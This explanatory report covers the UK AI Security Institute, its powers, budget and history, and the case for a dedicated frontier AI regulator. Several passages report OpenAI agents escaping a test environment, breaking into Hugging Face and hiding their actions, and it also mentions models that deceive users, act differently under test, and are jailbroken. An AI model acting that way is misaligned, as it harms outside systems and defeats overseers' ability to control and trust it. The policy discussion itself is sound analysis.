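# Dedicated regulators for frontier AI and the record of the UK AI Security Institute

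## What a frontier AI regulator and a government safety institute are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these models, and governments disagree about who should oversee those companies. One option is a dedicated regulator with legal power to demand information from developers and to hold back a dangerous model. The United Kingdom has instead, since November 2023, run a state institute that tests frontier models with the developers' consent and reports to ministers. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are shortened to AISI. AISI is not a regulator, though commentators often call it Britain's AI regulator. It cannot set rules for companies, fine them or keep a model off the market, and much of the British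 debate is about whether some public body should have these powers.

### Why one model has thousands of uses

Frontier models learn their behaviour from examples, whereas programmers write out what ordinary software does. In this process, called deep learning, a network of simple processing units adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, its weights, as it works through the examples. Training uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments agreed to at a 2023 summit. The model can summarise a contract, write a computer program and answer a question about chemistry, though nobody built it specifically for any of those tasks. Its developer sells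 access through a chat application or a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to the model, so the same model can power a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking tool.

Making a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and many others build products on those companies' models. This complicates oversight, because a weakness in a model can turn up in every product that depends on it, while the supervisor of any one product sees only that product. Yet much harm also depends on the setting. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that some researchers think judging a model's safety requires looking at where and how people use it, not only at its capabilities.

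The term "frontier" also has no fixed definition. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, acknowledges that the term is contested and uses it to mean "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI", plus any narrow, single-task system with a high potential for harm. That is precise enough for a research body, which can test whatever looks most worrying, but a law needs a clearer boundary. Legislators often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply.

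### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data, then pre-train a base model on it, which takes most of the computing power. In post-training they refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers, and can train it to refuse harmful requests. Next they combine it with other software, such as web access or a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Trained refusals and filters are the main safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers then deploy the model, inside the company or to customers, and finally monitor and update it.

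A public body could step in at any of these points. It could require notice of a large training run. Once a model exists, the body could test what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. The law could also set an approval gate, which keeps a model off the market until a public body has cleared it. After release, the body could collect incident reports or order a withdrawal. Withdrawal does not work for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies.

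Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that these uses face limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicines. A drug company must file trial protocols and results with the US regulator before and during testing, whereas AI developers' legal duties begin mainly when they release a system to outsiders.

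That timing would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. Rough recounts that they got online, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. A body whose powers began at release would have had no authority over that test.

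A single check before release is also less informative for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the standard lifecycle suits models with fairly distinct phases of development, validation and deployment. Agents act in varied real settings, where their behaviour is hard to predict from pre-deployment tests alone.

### Three kinds of public body

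A safety institute studies and tests advanced AI and advises on it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each is a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes mainly test models, but they also do research, help to write standards and cooperate with other governments. Developers give them access to models voluntarily and can withdraw it. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of powers has helped the institutes to stay small, expert and out of political fights. They also suspect that companies cooperate partly because they fear stronger enforcement if they refuse.

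A general regulator has real powers over a field that isn't specific to AI. Britain has one for data protection, another for medicines and others for finance and online safety, and each deals with AI when a firm in its field uses it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* describes how British ministers set up no central AI regulator and relied on the existing ones to handle AI in their own fields. This approach is also called point-of-use regulation, because the rules apply where someone uses a model and not where a developer builds it.

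A frontier AI regulator would have legal powers over the developers of frontier AI, and regulating them would be its only main task. Britain has no such body. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Rough reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by mid-October 2026.

Institutions don't always fit one category. The European Union's AI Office regulates the whole AI market, which extends far beyond frontier models, and it also has a safety unit that does much of what a safety institute does.

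### One test result, three bodies

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A developer gives AISI access to a model that it plans to release in a week. Before the release, the testers find that questions phrased in a certain way get past the safeguards, and the model gives a novice usable help with making a dangerous pathogen.

On Wednesday morning AISI can call the developer, explain how its testers got the answers and offer to test a repaired version. It can also brief ministers and the security services. It would probably not publish the details. *Our First Year*, an account by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and technology chief at the time, explains that results often contain sensitive material. If the developer thinks the danger is exaggerated, it can still release the model the following week.

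Ministers can also press developers to act, but so far they have only made requests. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had AISI publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

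Requests and warnings can work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies still released the models, and they themselves judged that the extra safeguards were enough. AISI's lack of power matters most when it disagrees with a developer about whether safeguards are enough.

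A general regulator has little basis for acting that Wednesday, because no bank or hospital uses the model yet. The data protection regulator could ask whether the developer trained it on personal data lawfully, and the medicines regulator would take an interest if the company meant to sell it as a medical device, but neither inquiry would address the pathogen risk. Once the model is inside products, more regulators may gain authority over it, each over the part within its remit.

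What a frontier regulator could do depends on its statute. A stop power is the legal authority to delay, restrict or end the training, release or supply of a model. A regulator with this power could immediately forbid a release and restrict use by the developer's own staff until the safeguards worked. Under an approval gate, it would not need to issue an order, because the developer could not release the model without clearance. If the law only required developers to file reports, the regulator would have to persuade the company to act on any concerns, much as AISI does.

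The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. An order from a British regulator might keep a model out of the British market, but it would be hard to enforce against a release in California, and harder still if the model were open-weight.

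The case also assumes that AISI had access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill, which did not secure access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked companies to hold new models back. A frontier regulator could have the right to demand a model for testing. Ministers have begun to seek a similar power through an amendment to a cyber security bill that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises as too broad.

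### How the UK institute began

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Besides safety research, the taskforce's job included finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities. The government's white paper on AI regulation, published in spring 2023, stressed innovation. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, later acknowledged to a House of Lords committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the emphasis had moved towards safety.

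On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and that month the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research team, while the taskforce's other work stayed with the parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department gave the institute the mission of keeping Britain and the rest of the world from being surprised by "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers.

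The founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and has no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and it does not designate any system as safe. A year later, when the institute had evaluated 16 models, Ilott and Leung repeated that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that companies were ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still described the institute as "not a regulator". By then AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

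Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that the growth he hoped for depended on dealing with AI's risks. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

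In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The founding paper supports them only in part. One of its four areas for early evaluations was societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and harm to privacy, and the institute's work in that area shrank. Research continued on whether people could lose control of AI systems, though few people would call that security in the everyday sense. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control and autonomy among its research areas, along with human influence and societal resilience.

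One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, and feared that a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, was more worried about the turn to defence. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in national security, which include cyber vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive training data. But she warned against superficial scrutiny that would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

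AISI issues no certificates, so it cannot formally clear a model for military or any other use. A developer can still tell customers that a state institute has tested its model, and some will be reassured. The insulation from developers that Khlaaf wants is harder to achieve, because AISI needs their goodwill to get models before release.

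## The arguments for and against a dedicated regulator

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a detailed early case for legal powers over frontier developers in July 2023, four months before AISI opened. It called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and some of the companies that such rules would bind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One of them, Jade Leung, then worked at OpenAI and later became AISI's technology chief.

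They did not say who should handle enforcement, and a footnote leaves open whether it should be a new agency or an existing one. The case for a dedicated regulator must show both that someone should have legal power over frontier developers and that a new body with no other main task should hold it. Many arguments support only the first claim.

### Dangers that start with the model

Anderljung and colleagues first argue that a model's capabilities are hard to predict. Its average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can arrive suddenly, as when language models became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The argument can hold either way, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Sometimes they do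 so just by asking the model to reason step by step, and sometimes by training it further on specialist data or connecting it to a search engine.

Safeguards are also unreliable, because people who want to misuse a model keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help it should refuse. Capabilities spread too, since running a copy of a frontier model costs far less than training one, so far more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Rivals can also catch up without copying a model. DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

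If this is right, a government that waits for harm before it regulates may find that people it cannot reach already have the dangerous capability. Rules for sectors such as hospitals and banks would not help much, since a criminal with a copied model belongs to no regulated sector. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that oversight has to cover development and release as well as use.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that chatbots' help with pathogens was as dangerous as headlines suggested. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour to students with no scientific training. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They reasoned that if a library helps nearly as much as a model, governments might do better to control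 laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. They compared the alarm with the panic over synthetic biology in 2010, when people feared home-made viruses that did not materialise.

Newer models have weakened this reply, since by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. But Guha and colleagues were right to ask how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. Anderljung and colleagues apply the same test, counting a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm.

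### What developers know, and who else could check

There is also an economic argument. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while other people bear most of the damage from a cyber-attack or epidemic that the model makes easier. The developer also knows far more about the model than any official. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect the public to keep relying on large developers for knowledge about risks, even if governments pass robust rules and outside testing grows.

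One reply is that companies already have reasons to be careful. In the United States, for instance, they have a general legal duty to take reasonable care and can expect lawsuits if they cause a disaster. But courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Voluntary promises have not made up for these limits, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding rules. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

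The information gap could justify a milder measure than a regulator with a stop power, such as a duty to disclose. But Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure law may demand information that nobody can collect, and that the agency receiving the reports needs experts who can check them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European reporting duty also has key limitations, and that incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could go unreported unless officials interpret the law according to its purpose.

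As the pathogen example showed, general regulators have little to act on before a model is in a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers never suit regulation at the point of use. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this and may be the victims, so it makes little sense to regulate them.

Parliament could fill this gap by giving an existing regulator the extra duty, so the gap does not prove that Britain needs a new body. The argument for a new one depends mostly on expertise. Few people can test a frontier model well, and spreading them across many regulators may leave each with too few to do the work. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models.

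Guha and colleagues counter that existing agencies have knowledge a central body would lack. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the earliest in 1995, and a single AI licensing body might duplicate such work. But their example concerns particular uses of AI, and medical device experts have no special skill in judging whether a chatbot can help to build a weapon. A stronger objection is that a government can pool experts without giving them legal powers, as Britain has done with AISI. Scarce expertise is a good reason for a central body, but a regulator needs further justification, such as evidence that developers withhold access or ignore warnings.

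### If harm depends on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of controls on models. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a powerful but ordinary general-purpose technology. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful tools, and spreading it through society. They expect the spread to be slow because firms have to build products and reorganise work around them.

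The slow diffusion of AI is a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It has little bearing on misuse, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company to use AI. The paper's argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

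Both camps accept that whether a model's output is harmful depends on context. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of persuasive writing, which is useful in a company's internal messages and harmful in a propaganda campaign. A developer can't tell how the writing will be used. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want rules for developers, write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and think safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model.

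Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and distributed fixes faster. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders learned to use them. To guard against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

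By contrast, they expect restrictions on models to escalate. Open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight releases and perhaps license each new model. They ask supporters of such powers to say in advance where the restrictions would end. That is a reasonable demand, and a proposal that leaves the limits of a regulator's stop power vague does not meet it.

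Yet several of the harms in dispute don't fit their argument well. There are probably few innocent settings in which an anonymous novice needs complete instructions for a pathogen, so context matters less here than it does for persuasive writing. Incidents during internal testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, also have no downstream user to blame, because the developer is the user.

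Resilience and regulation can also coexist. Anderljung and colleagues recommend DNA screening too, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is more useful if somebody uses it to repair hospitals' software. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have been poor at resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money.

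### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed AI licences to the US Senate in 2023. Supporters of licensing often point to industries in which companies need permission before doing something dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation and banking, and compare a licence to release a model with the requirement that companies test a drug properly before selling it.

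Guha and colleagues describe how such approval works for vaccines in the United States. A company sends the FDA details of the product and its manufacture, laboratory and clinical results, and a draft label, then waits for an extensive review and sometimes an inspection. The procedure depends on a defined product, agreement on what counts as benefit and harm (the trial's endpoints), and trials that can measure both.

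Developers update frontier models, connect them to new tools and change their filters, and any of these changes can alter what a model does. A licensing body would have to decide which changes require a new application. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices get some updates approved in advance, but this does not cover using a device in a new setting or for a different group of patients.

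Choosing what to measure is also a problem. A vaccine trial measures protection against a particular disease, and a car crash test imitates common accidents. Developers do not build frontier models for a single task, so there is no obvious standard for their overall performance.

Testers have methods for trials of AI models, but Anderljung and colleagues described them in 2023 as at an early stage and warned that models can behave differently in testing and in use. There is also little time for trials. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took about ten months in 2018, down from years in the late 1980s, and researchers suspect that part of the reduction came from accepting weaker evidence. If rivals match a new capability within months, a ten-month review could take longer than the model stays at the frontier.

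The comparison with medicines therefore fails if the regulator has to certify that a model is safe in general. It works better for a few severe harms. A regulator could test whether novices with the model get further towards making a dangerous pathogen than novices without it, which gives a measurable endpoint and a control group. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that testers should have to show "high confidence" that skilled attackers cannot use a model to improve non-state groups' ability to make biological weapons. Experts would still have to decide what counts as high confidence, and the result would hold only for the version tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time.

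Aviation offers a precedent for oversight during development. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, even for research. But a regulator with strong legal powers can still know little about what it regulates. Hadfield and Clark blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on a regulator that was short of money and relied heavily on the manufacturer to certify its own systems.

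Reactor safety and nuclear weapons control are separate matters. Reactor operators need a licence for each site and face continuous inspection, security vetting and formal training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say AI laboratories could conceivably come under similar oversight. Weapons control depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, which is only partly true because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train a leading model. But anyone can copy the weights of a finished model, and inspectors cannot recover the copies. Reactor-style supervision of a few large developers therefore looks more feasible than uranium-style control of models they have already released.

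### Tests that go out of date

A rule written early may use the wrong criterion. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Legislators used the computing threshold as a rough stand-in for the next generation of models, but no research showed that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

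The same month, OpenAI released o1, which did better on mathematics and coding largely because it used more computation to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at those tasks and almost certainly fell below the threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. They also show that the number is hard to calculate, since it is unclear whether a developer should count the computation used to generate artificial training data or spent on failed training runs. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it while progress came from ever larger training runs, and that rules built on that relationship work less well if it weakens.

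The Institute for Law & AI calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that a legal rule relies on a stand-in that fails to track the rule's purpose. Inside a company, the effect could be worse than wasted paperwork, because safety staff have limited time and would have to put a compulsory test first. An online post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, describes a fictional engineer who has found a new danger. Her manager tells her that the safety team's job is to get the model through the official test, though everyone knows the test is out of date.

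Anderljung and colleagues also warned in 2023 that premature action could lock in bad rules and that licensing the models of that time might burden developers too heavily. They proposed investing first in standards and testing methods, and updating requirements regularly. *Radical Optionality* likewise argues for building the state's capacity while the risks remain uncertain, on the assumption that a technology this important will eventually need some government oversight. On this view, it can make sense for a government to hire the people who will write detailed rules before it is time to write them.

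The problem of ageing tests may even favour a dedicated regulator, because a specialist body can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend an Act. The drawback is that this gives the regulator more discretion. But a government without a licensing law may still block models, and developers then have no published standard to meet or challenge. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, and a Hoover Institution paper notes that the order explicitly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet by August ARI (2026) was reporting that the Trump administration regularly prevented releases on criteria it had not specified.

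### Incumbents and capture

Licences can protect the firms that already have them from competition. Guha and colleagues cite research that puts the median cost of bringing a new medicine to the American market at about $1.1 billion, in an industry with high barriers to entry. A large AI company can manage months of testing and legal work that may put a small rival out of business. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of Guha and colleagues' work, says licensing could also impede useful safety research by people with few resources.

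Large developers' enthusiasm for legislation adds to this suspicion. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's appeared in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence against any particular proposal, since a company can support a rule because it's sensible, but it is a good reason to look at who would bear the costs.

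How much a regulator would harm competition depends largely on the threshold at which its rules apply. The cost of training already keeps most companies away from the frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms. Rules for those firms alone would probably exclude few start-ups that could otherwise compete with them. Restrictions on open-weight models would do more damage to competition, because smaller companies build on those models cheaply. They would also hinder outside researchers, who use the models to find flaws.

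Regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the companies it oversees, can happen without bribery. Hadfield and Clark list lobbying, overlapping professional networks and dependence on information from industry as causes. A frontier AI regulator would be exposed to all three because it would oversee a handful of rich companies, hire from the same small pool of experts as they do and rely on them to explain their technology. A body that covers many industries has less reason to please any one of them.

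Anderljung and colleagues recommend familiar protections against regulatory capture, such as a waiting period before former officials may work for companies they regulated, staff rotation, independent experts and the involvement of a wide range of groups in rule-making. They also note that a regulator without its own expertise is easier to capture. Waiting periods could make it harder to build that expertise if researchers turn down public jobs that would restrict where they can work next.

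Regulatory capture is a weaker reason to prefer a voluntary institute than it may seem. AISI also hires from the industry, and it needs developers' goodwill to test their models, whereas a regulator with a right of access could annoy developers without losing access to their models. But companies gain less by influencing AISI, because it can't grant them permission to do anything or keep their competitors out.

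### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such companies change more slowly than their models, and an official can understand a research budget more easily than a training method.

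The approach also covers dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might also combine two models that are each fairly harmless alone, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A rule about the company's conduct could cover that combination, which rules about individual models could miss.

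There would also be no need to define a "new model", because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found and the precautions it had taken. It could report separately before making a decision that carried serious extra risk. Its duties could be limited to these reports or also include appointing a chief risk officer, independent audits or inspections like those at a nuclear plant.

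Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank fails. A released AI model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on whether the developer keeps watching for new attacks and fixing its safeguards.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. Evasion would also be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models from small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to that. They still think the largest developers would need separate attention, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies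 first.

Their proposal specifies what the rules apply to but not who enforces them. It still suits a dedicated regulator fairly well, because continuous supervision of a few companies requires staff who know those companies, as bank supervisors know their banks.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that any government can build good enough testing technology in-house, because public bodies struggle to recruit top engineers and the engineers they do hire lack the incentives and support to innovate. They propose "regulatory markets" instead, in which governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which said it differed from self-regulation because governments, not the companies, decide what outcomes regulation must achieve. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies these firms would oversee.

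For biological weapons, the scheme would work roughly like this. The government would set a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A public panel of experts would examine the firms that apply and license those whose methods can show that a model does not significantly help terrorists. Each developer would choose and pay one of the licensed firms. The panel would keep checking the results, and would suspend or cancel the licence of any firm that was too lenient with its clients. In principle, the firms would compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcome. A firm could also obtain licences from several countries, so that developers would not have to repeat every test in each one.

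The weakness of regulatory markets is that they would have few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and not many more than that develop frontier AI. A testing firm with one or two customers has a financial reason not to fail them. Credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, show how badly private gatekeepers can perform. The state would also still need experts to oversee the testing firms, though fewer than if it regulated AI developers directly.

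A related American idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. The Cato Institute points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees securities firms, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. An article in Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The article responds to the fear of capture by pointing to the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. These safeguards would require a supervisor with enough knowledge and independence to overrule the industry, and a dedicated regulator would need much the same.

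### What evidence could change the argument

Several of the premises are empirical, and the record of AISI and other public bodies can support or weaken them:

- **Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards show up before release.** If outside testers regularly find serious problems that the developer missed, early access is valuable. If most problems appear only in use, monitoring after release deserves more of the money.
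- **Frontier models add substantially to what attackers can do.** Controlled comparisons of people with and without a model bear on this directly.
- **Holding a model back buys useful time.** This depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, and on whether defenders make repairs in the meantime.
- **Developers cooperate without compulsion.** Refused access, late access and unfixed flaws would all count in favour of legal powers. Prompt repairs would count against them.
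- **General regulators cannot close the gap themselves.** Cases in which they obtained a model early, or changed how a developer built it, would weaken the argument for a new body.
- **A public body can hire and keep enough experts.** Without them, a regulator would depend on the companies for its judgements, whatever its powers.

How licensing frontier AI would affect competition is also an empirical question, but evidence from the licensing of medicines and professions can only suggest what might happen in an industry with so few firms.

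Other premises are partly moral or political. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts a company that has harmed nobody, and about whether ministers or independent officials should make that decision.

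## How the UK institute is set up, paid for and held to account

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal existence separate from the government. Its website calls it a directorate, which is a division of a ministry, and its employees are civil servants. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so no law lists its duties, protects its budget or limits what ministers may tell it to do.

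Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, has more protection than AISI because its powers and duties are in legislation, which ministers need Parliament to change. The journalist James Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that ministers changed which department oversees Ofcom when they reorganised the government in July 2026. Ofcom kept its powers and duties. Since 2023 ministers have renamed AISI, dropped bias from its remit and moved it to another department, all without an Act, and they could close it the same way.

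Closing the institute would be politically awkward. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But a later government with other priorities would face no legal obstacle to closing it.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but the state lacked the capability to enforce them. AISI has almost the opposite problem, because it has over a hundred specialists and only a handful of companies to examine, but no law to enforce.

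### The move to the Cabinet Office

Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week in office and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved there too. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI, to lead overall strategy.

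It is less clear who supervises the institute from day to day. James Ball describes AISI as the responsibility of a new unit at Number 10, and doubts how much of the government's AI work Narayan would oversee. Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member, and the government published his October speech under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, probably because the site had not been updated. Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

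Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, lead the institute. Ilott was director in late 2024, and by May 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. The leadership has therefore changed at least twice in about two years. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has provided more continuity as chair.

Jade Leung is vice-chair. She had been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

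### Money and computing power

AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million. DSIT's research spending plans then allotted it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports the same total. The plans cut AISI's annual budget by about 9 per cent before inflation, while the models it tests were becoming more capable.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but does not say what period it covers. If AISI received it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it all came in one year, the budget would triple and then fall back, which would make it hard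 to offer long-term jobs.

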